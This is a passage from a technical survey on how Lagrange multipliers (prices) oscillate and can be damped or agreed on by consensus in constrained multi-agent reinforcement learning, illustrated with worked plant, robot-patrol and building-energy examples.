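where l is the largest number of links on one path and s is the largest number of sources on one link. A single link with n sources gives 2/n again. *A Distributed Newton Method for Network Utility Maximization* (2010) compares two networks with three data flows each. The price iteration converges more slowly when all three flows share one link than when at most two do.

The number of agents matters because it changes how steeply total use falls as the price rises, and the step must be smaller than 2 divided by that steepness for the price to settle. If the plants' gains curved half as much, each plant would react twice as strongly and the bound on the step would halve. The extreme case is the plant that is indifferent at a price of 1. Its best response drops from 1 to 0 at that price, so no fixed step is small enough.

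### Noise, delays and agents that keep learning

A learning program does not know total use exactly. Suppose the measured total for the plants misses the true one by a random error with standard deviation σ, independently in each round. The price then never comes to rest. As long as all n plants stay active, total use fluctuates around the cap with a standard deviation of

σ √( nη/(2 − nη) ).

For three plants and σ = 1, this is 0.18 units at η = 0.02, 0.65 at η = 0.2 and 1.73 at η = 0.5. Noise causes large swings even when the step is well below the stability limit. *Network Utility Maximization Revisited* (2016) describes the same trade-off, in which larger steps explore faster but with more variance. It also gives a counterexample in which an algorithm with a constant step may not converge.

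The indifferent plant fares worse because nothing pulls it back to the solution. If it measures p from 100 independent decisions per round, the typical error is 0.05. At η = 0.1, each error shifts the price by about 0.005. After 1,000 rounds, these shifts typically leave the plant about 0.16 from the solution, even if it started exactly there.

Delays reduce the largest safe step. If the price update for the plants uses the excess from one round earlier, the condition tightens from η < 2/n to η < 1/n. With a delay of five rounds, the limit is about 0.28/n. With a one-round delay, even the cautious step of 0.2 makes the price oscillate. It rises from 0 to 2.88, falls to 1.66 and then approaches 2.

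Such delays are common when an action uses the resource some time after it is taken. In the supply chain studied in *Ready from Day 1* (2026), separate ordering policies for many products respond to one broadcast price for inbound capacity, but an order takes up that capacity only when the goods arrive. Low and Lapsley argue that prices in a network can still converge when links and sources use outdated information, provided the gaps between updates are bounded.

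The right price also changes as agents keep learning. Suppose the plants become more productive, so that the right price rises by 0.03 per round. The actual price can rise that fast only if the plants exceed their cap by 0.03/η units in every round, which is 0.15 units at a step size of η = 0.2 and 1.5 units at η = 0.02. A small step size reduces noise but makes this lag worse, so no single step size is best for both.

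Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, attribute the overshoot they see in training to the combination of noisy cost estimates, drifting policies, and an integral controller that lags behind both. The overshoot is most visible early on, when policies are far from meeting the limit and large violations accumulate in the multiplier.

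A network that sets a separate multiplier for each state can create another cycle. Once the policy avoids a dangerous state, the training data contain few examples of it. According to Zhang and colleagues, who developed the multiplier network described earlier, the network can then unlearn a penalty that is still needed. The policy may return to the state as a result.

### Averages that hide violations

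The accumulation that makes the price lag also keeps average use within the limit. After T rounds, the price has risen by at least η times the sum of all excesses. Rearranging gives

average excess ≤ (λ_T − λ₀)/(ηT).

If the price stays bounded, the right side goes to zero as T grows, no matter how much use swings. In the cycle with η = 0.7, the price never exceeds 4.2, so the average excess over 1,000 rounds is at most 0.006 units, and its actual value is −0.2.

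This bound covers only the limit. If the agents find their best response in every round and the price starts at zero, their average reward falls short of the best permitted reward by at most η/2 times the mean squared excess. For the three plants at η = 0.7, the shortfall is 6.8, and the maximum under this bound is 13.5. The shortfall is small when the steps are small, so the average iterate can be nearly optimal while the last iterate is still oscillating.

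To use the average iterate, a designer has to store the policy from every round and draw one at random. Lu and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds only in expectation over this draw, and that the chosen policy may break the limit badly. In the three-plant cycle, half of all draws give a policy that uses 15 units. Independent agents also need the shared signal described earlier so that they all draw the same round. Most practitioners instead deploy the last policy, to which the guarantee does not apply. The three plants then use either 15 units or 2.6, depending on whether training stopped after an odd or an even number of rounds.

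Researchers measure performance during learning by regret, the total shortfall compared with the best permitted policy. They keep a similar total for violations. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, distinguish two ways of adding up violations over K episodes:

signed: Σₖ (Cₖ − d), and positive part: Σₖ max(0, Cₖ − d).

In the signed sum, slack in one episode cancels a violation in another, which Efroni and colleagues call cancellation of errors. Summing only the positive part from each episode counts every violation in full.

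For the plant that alternates between always running and never running, it makes a large difference whether we sum signed violations or only the positive ones. Over 1,000 rounds, the plant exceeds its allowance by 0.5 in 500 rounds and stays under it by 0.5 in the other 500. The signed violations sum to zero, while the positive ones sum to 250, a total that grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The signed reward shortfall is also zero, because the plant earns 1 when it breaks the limit and 0 when it doesn't, and the best permitted policy earns 1/2.

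Efroni and colleagues analysed four algorithms. For the two that solve a linear program over occupancy measures, they proved that the positive part grows at most in proportion to √K, up to logarithmic factors. For the two that adjust a multiplier, they could bound only the signed sum and left open whether a stronger guarantee was possible. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) attributes the difference to oscillation, which keeps individual policies from coming close to meeting the limit.

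In simulations by Müller and colleagues, the standard primal-dual method did better than their damped version on the signed measure but worse on the positive part, which confirms that the weakness lies in the method and not just in the proofs. They proved that the damped version's positive part grows no faster than K^0.93 over K episodes, the first such result for an efficient primal-dual algorithm. The guaranteed average violation per episode therefore goes to zero, but halving it takes more than 16,000 times as many episodes. The damped version did better in simulations than this bound suggests. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) improved the rate to √K, up to logarithmic factors, so halving the guaranteed average takes about four times as many episodes.

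Unlike a bound on the signed sum, a bound on the positive part also limits how often large violations can happen. If the positive parts sum to at most R over all episodes, at most R/ε episodes can exceed the limit by ε or more.

Averaging over training runs can also hide the problem. If half the runs of the three-plant example are at 15 units in each round and the other half are at 2.6, the mean stays at 8.8. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) therefore plots single runs when it compares a standard primal-dual method with a damped one.

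## Ways to damp the multiplier or follow its swings

To keep the multiplier from overshooting, a designer can add a term that makes it fall before use is back at the limit. Take the plant that is indifferent at a price of 1, and let x = p − 1/2 be its excess. Its endless circling around the solution then follows x″ + x = 0, the equation of a spring without friction. Now add K times the current excess to the price. The price then changes at the rate x + Kx′, and because x′ = 1 − λ,

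x″ + K x′ + x = 0.

The new term acts as friction. For K below 2, the plant spirals in towards the solution, and its swings shrink like e^(−Kt/2). At K = 2, it settles without oscillating. A much larger K slows convergence. At K = 10, the remaining error shrinks by only about 10 percent per unit of time.

### Proportional and derivative control

Stooke and colleagues brought this idea to learned multipliers in 2020, using a PID controller, the standard tool of industrial control. PID stands for proportional, integral and derivative. With C the measured cost and d the limit, each round computes

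I ← max(0, I + C − d)

λ ← max(0, K_P (C − d) + K_I I + K_D max(0, C − C_prev)),

where C_prev is the cost in the previous round. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the ordinary update with step size K_I. The integral I is still necessary, because the other two terms vanish once the cost rests at the limit, and only I can then keep the price positive.

For a policy with many weights, the proportional term changes the damping matrix of Platt and Barr from A to

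A + β ∇g ∇gᵀ,

where g is the excess and β the strength of the term. The added matrix can never reduce the damping. It supplies friction along ∇g, the direction in which the policy crosses the limit.

On its own, the derivative term turns the plant's equation into (1 + K_D)x″ + x = 0, which adds inertia but no friction, so the swings become slower without shrinking. The rule above applies the term only while the cost is rising, which slows the rise but not the fall, and the plant still swings equally far in both directions. The derivative term is therefore useful mainly when something else supplies the friction.

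Stooke and colleagues tested these rules in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot earns reward by reaching goals and incurs a cost when it touches hazards. In one task with a twelve-jointed, four-legged robot, integral control with K_I = 0.01 oscillated at cost limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200. Adding proportional control with K_P = 1 damped the oscillations at all four limits. Derivative control removed the remaining overshoot and made the cost approach its limit more slowly.

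In a second task with the same robot and a limit of 50, they varied K_I over several orders of magnitude. Raising K_I alone made the oscillations smaller and faster until they disappeared, but it also reduced the return. With K_P at 0.25 or 1, most oscillations fell to the noise level for K_I above 10⁻⁴, and returns stayed fairly high for K_I below 10⁻¹. The usable range of K_I therefore spanned about three orders of magnitude.

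Fast integral control reduced return because, at K_I = 0.1, the weight on cost in the policy update, λ/(1 + λ), jumped between its extremes. In many rounds the robot therefore learned almost nothing about reward. With K_I = 0.001 and a proportional term, the weight was fairly steady, and the robot could keep improving its reward in every round.

Stooke and colleagues compared settings by adding up only the positive violations during training. Proportional control reduced this total, averaged over four runs per setting, in all four tasks they compared when K_I was below 0.1. Above 0.1, the integral term dominated.

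All three gains, like the ordinary step size, depend on the units of reward. When Stooke and colleagues multiplied rewards by ten, the effect was the same as dividing the gains by ten, unless they also rescaled the cost gradient as described earlier.

A proportional term also passes measurement noise directly into the price. With a gain of 2, the indifferent plant's typical measurement error of 0.05 moves the price by 0.1, twenty times as much as an integral step of 0.1 would. Stooke and colleagues smoothed the proportional and derivative signals for this reason.

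### A moving target and an estimated disturbance

Zhang and colleagues, who attributed overshoot to noise, drifting policies and lag, use active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). They combine everything that moves the cost, apart from the multiplier, into one unknown disturbance f:

C″ = f − λ.

The paper prints a plus sign before λ, but only a minus sign fits its final update rule. An auxiliary equation called an observer compares the cost's actual change with the change the multiplier should have caused. It uses the difference to estimate the disturbance f, and the multiplier then cancels the estimated disturbance. A gain ω sets the speed of the estimation.

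The method also gives the cost a moving target r(t) instead of pushing it to the limit at once. If the cost starts at C₀ and is not yet changing, the target is

r(t) = d + (C₀ − d)(1 + ct)e^(−ct).

With a starting cost of 100, a limit of 25 and c = 0.1, the target is about 80 after 10 time units and 28 after 50. The method thus allows violations early in training so that the multiplier does not build up and overshoot.

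Substituting the observer into the control rule gives, for e = C − r and two further gains k₁ and k₂,

λ = (k₁ + ωk₂) e + (k₂ + ω) e′ + ωk₁ ∫ e dt − r″.

Apart from the last term, this is a PID rule applied to the distance from the moving target. If the target were fixed at the limit, a PID controller with suitable gains could produce the same behaviour. The new parts are the moving target and a procedure that sets ω during training based on how sharply the cost's acceleration has been changing.

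Zhang and colleagues combined the three kinds of update with four standard learning algorithms. PPO and TRPO learn from fresh experience, while DDPG and TD3 also reuse old experience. In a task where a simulated racing car must reach goals, the cost exceeded its limit for these shares of training:

| Learning algorithm | Integral control | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 80.9% | 72.3% | 47.1% |
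| TRPO | 64.3% | 49.3% | 34.0% |
| DDPG | 71.4% | 72.1% | 68.4% |
| TD3 | 75.3% | 73.3% | 71.2% |

The differences for DDPG and TD3 are smaller than the variation between runs. In a second task, where a car pushes a box, ADRC also clearly helped TD3, reducing violations from 70.5 percent under PID to 40.6 percent.

In a separate comparison with PPO on the racing task, the full method exceeded the limit for 33 percent of training, compared with 65 percent without the moving target and 79 percent for PID, so much of the gain comes from the target. The method still needs tuning. Raising k₁ from 0.01 to 1 increased the violation rate from 20 to 70 percent, although even the worst setting was better than PID.

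ADRC also improved the final policies. In a swimming task with PPO, it cut the violation rate from 28 to 14 percent, while the average reward fell only from 30.1 to 29.4.

### The augmented Lagrangian

The augmented Lagrangian method, which dates from 1969, adds friction through the agents' objective. It subtracts a penalty on the squared excess. When the constraint is active, the objective is

J − λg − (c/2)g²,

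where c sets the strength of the penalty. Its gradient is ∇J − (λ + cg)∇g, so the agents learn as if the price were λ + cg. For the indifferent plant this again gives x″ + c x′ + x = 0, the equation for proportional control with K = c.

*Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) proves that this match is general. For equality constraints, proportional-integral control and the augmented Lagrangian produce exactly the same sequence of policies, given matching starting values and one gradient step per price update. For inequality constraints, the sequences differ, but both methods settle at the same points. The paper also proves that a large enough proportional gain removes oscillations near a solution, while an excessive one makes the problem badly conditioned and can slow convergence. The indifferent plant shows the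 first effect at K = 2 and the second at K = 10.

The equivalence has a useful consequence for teams that randomise independently. No fixed price makes the two plants that earn only together each run half the time, which is the best they can do without a shared signal. But if the price includes c times the current excess, and they learn gradually, the excess e = p + q − 1 follows

e″ + 2(c − 1)e′ + 2αe = 0,

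where α is the integral gain. With c below 1 the friction is negative and the plants move away from the solution. With c above 1 they settle there. This agrees with the theorem of Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien that a sufficiently large gain stabilises every well-behaved local solution, including those that ordinary price updates cannot reach.

The equivalence fails if the agents take several policy steps between price updates. From the second step onwards, proportional-integral control holds the price fixed, while the augmented Lagrangian keeps adjusting the effective price λ + cg as the excess changes. For example, suppose the indifferent plant fully maximises its objective in every round, starting from a price of 0.98. At a fixed price of 0.98, it always runs (p = 1). With the augmented Lagrangian and c = 0.1, it chooses p = 0.7, the update raises the price to 1, and in the next round it chooses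 p = 1/2.

### Regularising the price or the policy

Another way to add friction is to make the price decay. If the plant's price update subtracts τλ, the price changes at the rate x − τλ. The price can come to rest only when the excess x equals τλ. The plant is still indifferent only at λ = 1, so it ends up running with probability 1/2 + τ. Writing z = x − τ for the distance from this resting point gives

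z″ + τ z′ + z = 0.

The decay damps the price swings but leaves use τ above the cap. With τ = 0.1, the swings shrink by 27 percent per circuit and the plant runs 60 percent of the time instead of 50. With τ = 0.01, it runs 51 percent of the time, but the swings shrink by only 3 percent per circuit. In general, the excess is τ times the final price, so violations are larger for scarcer resources. A designer who can estimate that price can lower the cap in advance to compensate.

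This bias is less obvious in some controllers. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, still saw oscillations with PID control and replaced the integral with a weighted average of past excesses. This prevents a very unsafe early policy from keeping the multiplier high for a long time. But once the system settles, the average equals the current excess, so the multiplier is (K_P + K_I) times that excess. If the gains add up to 10, holding the multiplier at 1 requires a permanent excess of 0.1.

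Regularising the policy has a different effect. Many algorithms reward a policy for its entropy, a measure of how random its choices are. With an entropy bonus of weight τ, the plant's best response becomes

p = 1/(1 + e^((λ − 1)/τ)),

a smooth curve instead of a jump at λ = 1. Its steepest slope is 1/(4τ), so a price step below 8τ is now small enough to converge. The plant meets its limit exactly, because the price itself doesn't decay. In larger problems, the cost is some lost reward, because the bonus also favours randomness where it is not useful.

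Lu and colleagues combine entropy regularization with multiplier decay and prove that the last policy converges. In their bounds, the loss of reward has a term proportional to the entropy weight, and the constraint violation has a term proportional to the decay rate. Greater accuracy requires reducing both the entropy weight and the decay rate, which weakens the damping and lengthens training.

Their basic method nearly solves the agent's problem at every multiplier value. A version that needs less computation takes one policy step per multiplier update. This works because a small change in the multiplier moves the best policy only slightly, so a policy close to the old best policy is still close to the new one, and the next step reduces the remaining distance. With k steps per multiplier update and a good starting policy, the number of policy updates needed for an error of ε grows as ε to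 the power −(2 + 3/2ᵏ), so taking two steps instead of one improves the exponent from −3.5 to −2.75.

### Optimistic updates

An optimistic update assumes that the latest change in the excess will continue. For the price, it is

λ ← λ + η(gₖ + (gₖ − gₖ₋₁)),

which equals proportional-integral control with both gains set to η. Ding, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, apply optimism to the policy as well. In each round, a prediction step produces a provisional policy and price, and the real step then uses the gradients measured there.

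For the indifferent plant with η = 0.1, optimistic updates of both policy and price reduce the distance from the solution by about 0.5 percent per step, whereas simultaneous ordinary updates increase it by about the same amount. Optimistic updates also avoid the permanent excess that a decaying price causes. *ReLOAD* uses optimistic updates for both policy and price and guarantees that the last policy converges for step sizes below 1/2, but gives no convergence rate.

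Lu and colleagues compare the known guarantees by the number of policy updates needed for an error of ε. Ignoring logarithmic factors, they are:

| Method | Updates needed | Increase when ε halves | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues, regularised | 1/ε¹⁰ | 1,024 times | Episodes of fixed length |
| Ding and colleagues, regularised | 1/ε⁶ | 64 times | One constraint; runs may start in any state |
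| Lu and colleagues, augmented Lagrangian | 1/ε⁶ | 64 times | Nearly solves the problem at each price; runs may start in any state |
| Lu and colleagues, regularised, one policy step | 1/ε³·⁵ | 11 times | Needs a good starting policy |
| Lu and colleagues, regularised, full solution | 1/ε² | 4 times | Nearly solves the problem at each price |
| Ding and colleagues, optimistic | log(1/ε) | A fixed number more | One constraint; constants may be unbounded |

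These results apply to policies stored as tables. Lu and colleagues extend theirs to policies built from fixed features, provided the features can represent the value functions very accurately. No result in the table covers general neural networks. In tests on small problems, with settings chosen by grid search, Lu and colleagues' one-step method approached the best permitted policy faster than five earlier methods and without oscillating.

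### Damping with many agents

All the reinforcement learning experiments described so far in this section trained a single agent, so they do not show how to set the gains for a team. Plants like the earlier three give some indication. If n of them learn gradually and the price has a proportional gain β, total use U follows

U″ + (1 + nβ)U′ + nα(U − d) = 0.

The added friction grows with the number of plants. For three plants, β = 1/3 doubles the friction, so total use starts to oscillate only when the integral gain α exceeds 1/3, up from 1/12 without the added friction.

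The result reverses if the plants respond fully to each price before the next update. The condition for stability is then

η + 2K_P < 2/n,

so a proportional term reduces the largest safe integral step. For an optimistic price update, where K_P = η, the limit falls from 2/n to 2/(3n). Three plants with η = 0.25 converge quickly under the ordinary rule, but the optimistic rule makes their overshoots grow. This is the case Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien warn about, with many policy steps between price updates.

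An augmented Lagrangian that the plants solve together has no such limit. If the price step equals c, each round multiplies the price error by 1/(1 + nc). For three plants and c = 0.7, this factor is 0.32, whereas the ordinary update with η = 0.7 multiplies the error by −1.1. But the effective price λ + c(U − d) depends on every plant's current use, so the plants must exchange updated totals many times before each price update. If each plant responds only to the total from the previous round, the method becomes proportional control again.

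### Policies that follow the multiplier

State augmentation leaves the oscillation in place and gives the current multiplier to the policy as an extra input. Each training episode uses a randomly drawn multiplier, held fixed throughout, and the agents learn to maximise the priced reward at that value. They therefore learn a different policy for each multiplier. In operation, the policy's weights stay fixed, but the multiplier continues to rise and fall with measured use, and the agents switch policies as it changes.

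The two plants that earn only together show why this can be worthwhile. Their trained policy is to run when the price is below 1 and stay idle when it is above 1. If the price starts at 0.95 and the step is 0.1, both plants run and use 2 units, which raises the price to 1.05. They then stay idle, and the price returns to 0.95. On average, they use 1 unit and earn 1, twice what the best independent policies earn without a shared signal. Here the cycling price is the shared signal, and it lets the plants run at the same time.

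*Multi-agent assignment via state augmented reinforcement learning* (Agorio, Van Alen and colleagues, 2024) applies this to patrolling robots. There are more zones than robots, and each zone must have at least one robot in it for a required share of the time. Each zone has its own multiplier, which works as a bonus that rises while the zone is neglected.

Suppose one robot must divide its time between two zones. It always goes to the zone with the higher bonus. If the bonuses are equal, it has no preference, like the single plant at a price of 1, and may stay in one zone forever. A damped method could find a suitable random policy for a single robot. But robots that randomise independently will sometimes choose the same zone, where a second robot adds nothing. With cycling multipliers, the most neglected zone eventually has the highest bonus, and the team sends a robot there.

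The guarantee comes from the same bound that keeps average use within the limit during training, applied to each zone's shortfall. Here the average is taken over time in a single run of the actual robots, so no one has to store old policies or pick one at random.

In Agorio and colleagues' first experiment, two simulated robots patrolled four zones in a ten-metre square, each requiring a robot 30 percent of the time. These shares add up to 120 percent, more than one robot could meet. After 150,000 training episodes, the robots met all four requirements over a run of 200,000 steps, with the multipliers updated every 1,000 steps. The theorem does not cover this case, because it requires the shares to add up to at most the number of robots minus one, which is 100 percent for two robots. The robots also met their requirements in two more realistic simulations, one with collision avoidance and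 one on the floor plan of a real building.

In *Cooperative Multi-Agent Assignment over Stochastic Graphs via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Agorio, Van Alen and colleagues (2025) then tested five robots in six zones on a similar floor plan. The required shares ranged from 10 to 60 percent and added up to 210 percent. They trained one robot, copied its policy to the others, and then retrained the robots one at a time with the other policies fixed. In all five runs of 40,000 steps, the team met every requirement. Four robots spent most of their time in one zone each, while the fifth divided its time between two neighbouring zones with low requirements.

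This version also decays the multipliers by 1 percent per update to stop errors in the robots' information from accumulating. As with the indifferent plant, the decay weakens the guarantee. With six zones, under the theorem, each can fall short by up to √(0.01 × 6), or about 24 percentage points, which is more than the entire requirement of the two least demanding zones, although the robots did much better than this bound.

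State augmentation suits only limits on long-run averages. The two plants still exceed 1 unit whenever they run, as they do with a shared coin, and a patrolled zone can stay empty for many steps before its multiplier is high enough to attract a robot. Agents must also be able to switch tasks without losing much time, and their policies must work for the whole range of multipliers that occurs in operation. To take turns, agents must use nearly the same multipliers. The robots had no central computer to broadcast the multipliers, so each robot kept its own copy and updated it from one-bit reports passed between neighbours.

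## Agreeing on the price without a coordinator

Up to now, a simulator or coordinator has added up the agents' resource use and given every agent the new price. A fleet at sea may have neither. Each ship then has to update the price using only its own emissions and messages from nearby ships.

The standard solution is consensus, in which each agent keeps its own copy of the multiplier. In every round, the agent averages its copy with its neighbours' copies. It then compares its own use uᵢ with an equal share of the limit, d/N, and moves the result by the step size η times the difference:

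λᵢ ← max(0, Σⱼ wᵢⱼ λⱼ + η(uᵢ − d/N)).

The weight that agent i gives to agent j's copy is wᵢⱼ, which is zero if the two cannot communicate. An agent can learn little about the total excess from its own difference, but the N differences add up to that total, and averaging spreads each of them through the network.

### Three plants in a line

Take the three plants that share 9 units and would use 6, 5 and 4 units at a price of zero. Plant 2 can communicate with both of the others, but plants 1 and 3 cannot communicate with each other. Plant 2 gives a weight of 1/3 to each copy. Plants 1 and 3 give 2/3 to their own copy and 1/3 to plant 2's. With η = 0.6, the rounds are:

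| Round | Copies of the price | Use by each plant | Total use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 6, 5, 4 | 15 |
| 2 | 1.8, 1.2, 0.6 | 4.2, 3.8, 3.4 | 11.4 |
| 3 | 2.32, 1.68, 1.04 | 3.68, 3.32, 2.96 | 9.96 |
| 4 | 2.51, 1.87, 1.23 | 3.49, 3.13, 2.77 | 9.38 |
| Eventually | 2.64, 2, 1.36 | 3.36, 3, 2.64 | 9 |

Total use falls exactly as it did under a central price with a step of 0.2. Averaging doesn't change the mean of the copies, and the second part of the update raises that mean by 0.6 times a third of the total excess, or 0.2 times the total excess.

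However, the copies never quite agree. Plant 1 uses more than its 3 units and keeps raising its copy, while plant 3 uses less and keeps lowering its copy. The copies settle where averaging cancels these changes. The plants meet the cap but gain 32.09 in total instead of 32.5. With η = 0.06, the final copies are closer together, at 2.15, 2 and 1.85, but the distance to the right average price shrinks by only 6 percent per round instead of 60. A step size that shrinks over time can remove the disagreement completely.

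If the plants stop communicating, their prices go to 3, 2 and 1, and each plant uses 3 units, as it would under equal quotas. The total gain is 31.5. Consensus therefore gives a result between fixed quotas and a common price, depending on how strongly the plants average their prices compared with how far each moves its own copy.

### When one copy is too low

Suppose the plants' copies of the price are 2, 2 and 0. Plant 3 then uses 4 units instead of 2, and total use is 11. Averaging alone would change the copies to 2, 1.33 and 0.67, which spreads the error but leaves total use at 11. The use above the limit then raises the average price, and with η = 0.6 this excess shrinks by 60 percent per round.

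A copy that never changes does more damage. If a fault makes plant 3 keep its copy at 0 and send that value to plant 2, then with η = 0.06 the other two copies settle at only 0.98 and 0.61, and total use stays at 13.4 units. With η = 0.6, the faulty copy pulls the other two down less, and total use is 10.9. Small steps bring working copies close together, but they also make it easier for one faulty copy to pull down the rest.

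Amaya-Corredor and colleagues bound the effect of disagreement. Suppose a price change of 1 changes an agent's use by at most S, and let δ be the square root of the sum of squared differences between the copies and their average. Total use then differs from what it would be at the average price by at most

S √N δ.

An error of e in the average itself can add another S·N·e, so the agents need to agree on a price that is also accurate.

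### Agreeing on the wrong price

This can happen with a natural rule in which each agent moves its copy part of the way towards the plain average of its neighbours' copies. On the line, plant 2 then has twice the influence of either other plant, so copies of 0, 3 and 3 converge to 2.25, although their mean is 2.

Amaya-Corredor and colleagues use this rule and state that the copies converge to the same value as a central price. But their analysis shows that each agent's influence is proportional to its number of neighbours, so the copies stop moving when the excess weighted by those numbers is zero, even if the total excess is not. If the plant with the smallest demand is in the middle of the line, the copies settle at nearly equal values of about 1.75. Total use is 9.75, which exceeds the cap by 0.75. If the plant with the largest demand is in the middle, the price is 2.25 and the plants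 leave 0.75 units unused.

The weights in the table avoid this problem because the weights that all agents give to any one copy also add up to one. Such weights are called doubly stochastic. To achieve this, neighbours have to agree on each link's weight instead of choosing their weights separately.

### Consensus during training

*A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization*, by Kahe and Kebriaei, requires doubly stochastic weights and applies consensus while the agents are still learning. Each agent uses a running average of its own cost in the price update. Neighbours also average their critics' weights, so each agent learns to predict the team's priced cost, not just its own.

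The method needs no coordinator and the agents send messages only to neighbours, but every agent must still observe the full state and all the others' actions. The critics learn fastest and the prices slowest, with step sizes at step t of t^−0.6 for the critics, t^−0.75 for the policies and t^−0.9 for the prices. Kahe and Kebriaei prove that the agents' disagreement about the price goes to zero as the price steps shrink.

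The method was tested on a simulated market with five firms. Each firm chooses one of ten output levels, and the market price falls as total output rises. The shared limit amounts to keeping the average market price at or below 3.75. The five copies of the multiplier converged to a common value, and violations of the limit stayed near zero. The experiment did not include a comparison with a centrally set multiplier. Even this small market has a million combinations of states and joint actions, so requiring every agent to observe everything would be a serious burden in larger problems.

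### Consensus in operation

Amaya-Corredor and colleagues use consensus only after training. They train the building policies separately, with the price as an extra input (state augmentation). In operation, neighbouring buildings exchange one number per time step. Two policies, one for ordinary buildings and one for buildings with twice the demand, were enough for networks of 7 to 1,000 buildings. Training both took 27 minutes on a 16-core processor, and running time grew linearly with the number of buildings.

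They found that buildings without communication postponed demand indefinitely. This probably happened because the large buildings couldn't meet their demand within an equal share of the limit. The main test had seven buildings, two of them with double demand, and a limit of 27 percent of peak demand, or 47.1 kWh per time step on average. Without communication, each building compares its use with an equal share of 6.7 kWh. The communicating buildings drew 44.9 kWh in total, so if draw is proportional to demand, an ordinary building needs about 5 kWh and a large one about 10. The large buildings' prices rose to the maximum of 15, which fits this explanation.

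The results at other limits fit this explanation. At 40 percent of peak demand, an equal share is about 10 kWh, which leaves a large building no margin. The buildings still failed without communication. At 20 percent, the total limit is 35 kWh, which is less than the buildings' combined need, and they failed even with communication.

The experiment therefore shows that equal quotas fail, but not that agents always need to communicate. Quotas proportional to demand (5.2 and 10.5 kWh) might have worked without any messages. The advantage of consensus is that no one has to know the right quotas in advance.

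In ten pairs of runs, consensus performed almost as well as a central price based on exact total use. Its energy cost was 0.086 percent higher on average, and all runs met the limit. The two versions drew almost exactly the same amount from the grid, as expected, because the buildings must eventually meet all their demand. Use was also about 5 percent below the limit in both versions, so the runs barely tested the price.

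Prices averaged 1.49 with consensus and 2.11 with central updates. Unequal influence may explain part of this difference. A building's use changed by up to 8.44 kWh per unit of price, so if 2.11 is the right price, the bound above allows a violation of up to 36.6 kWh from the error in the average price alone. The actual violation was far smaller, and the theory does not explain why.

### Using only nearby agents' information

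Separate training works for buildings that share only a power line. In a traffic network, agents also affect each other directly, but a change at one junction takes time to reach distant ones. If an agent's next state depends only on its own action and the current states of its immediate neighbours, a change takes at least κ + 1 steps to affect an agent κ + 1 links away. By then, discounting has reduced the weight of the effect to γ^(κ+1). An agent can therefore ignore everyone more than κ links away, with an error of about that order.

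This works best over short horizons. Ignoring agents more than ten links away leaves a factor of 0.09 for γ = 0.8, but 0.90 for γ = 0.99. The number of joint states in a neighbourhood also grows quickly with κ. Ying and colleagues used this idea in a primal-dual actor-critic method in 2023. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues list that method as tested with at most 20 agents.

*Distributed primal-dual algorithm for constrained multi-agent reinforcement learning under coupled policies* points out that that method still gives every agent all the multipliers. The newer method, by Dai, Wang and colleagues, removes this requirement. Each agent has a private limit with its own price. Agents still need each other's prices, because one agent's behaviour affects how easily others can meet their limits. Each agent estimates the others' prices and policy weights from messages from its current neighbours.

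The communication links can be one-way and change from round to round, as long as messages from every agent can regularly reach every other agent. Plain averaging over such links would give some agents too much influence. The push-sum protocol corrects this by attaching a weight to each agent's number. Each agent divides both its number and its weight among the agents it can reach, then adds up the numbers and weights it receives. Dividing the total of the numbers by the total of the weights gives an unbiased estimate of the average.

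The policies can also respond directly to agents up to κₚ links away. Influence then travels up to κₚ links per step, and the error factor becomes γ^((κ+1)/κₚ). For γ = 0.8 and κ = 10, responding to agents two links away instead of one raises this factor from 0.09 to 0.29. In simulations of a wireless network, the method nevertheless outperformed earlier algorithms.

The price of a shared limit must reflect every agent's use, so agents can't ignore distant ones. A ship across the ocean uses up the same emission cap as one nearby.

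### Agreeing on actions as well as the price

Some limits require agents to coordinate each action. In *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, up to ten simulated agents must cover an equal number of landmarks without colliding. For every pair of agents, shared networks predict the reward and collisions from each pair of actions. The agents combine these predictions using the current price and exchange messages about which actions would work best for each pair.

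Ten agents form 45 pairs. Ten rounds take 900 messages in each direction at every time step, and each message contains 25 numbers. This is far more communication than consensus on a single price requires, but it replaces a search through about 10¹⁴ joint actions.

Each agent updates a local multiplier from its own collisions, but a central program averages these multipliers during training. All pairs need the same multiplier because otherwise their messages would refer to different objectives. The paper leaves averaging between neighbours to future work. The local multipliers can never fall because the limit allows no collisions.

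In the tests, the researchers set the price by hand. With three agents and prices between 0.05 and 1, the agents covered 70 to 82 percent of landmarks at a safety level of 93 to 99 percent. Near a price of zero, they headed for the same landmarks, which reduced both coverage and safety. At prices of 5 or more, they made erratic evasive movements that could cause new collisions. The tests show that the price controls the trade-off, but not that the local multipliers would find a good price.

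### Allowances instead of a common price

Agents can also coordinate by each keeping to its own limit on resource use. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Task Offloading in Wireless Edge Networks*, by Fox, De Pellegrini and Altman, mobile devices decide whether to process a task themselves, send it to a shared server or wait. Each device has an allowance θᵢ for how often it may use the server in the long run, and enforces it with its own multiplier. The devices need no common price and exchange nothing between allowance updates.

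Each device estimates congestion by assuming that the others use their full allowances. If n devices cause congestion d(n), it replaces the actual congestion with

d(1 + Σⱼ≠ᵢ θⱼ).

This gives the right average when d is linear. But suppose d(n) = (n − 1)², and each of ten devices independently uses the server 20 percent of the time. For a device using the server, the estimated congestion is then 3.24, while the true average is 4.68, because delays are disproportionately long on the occasions when many devices use the server at once.

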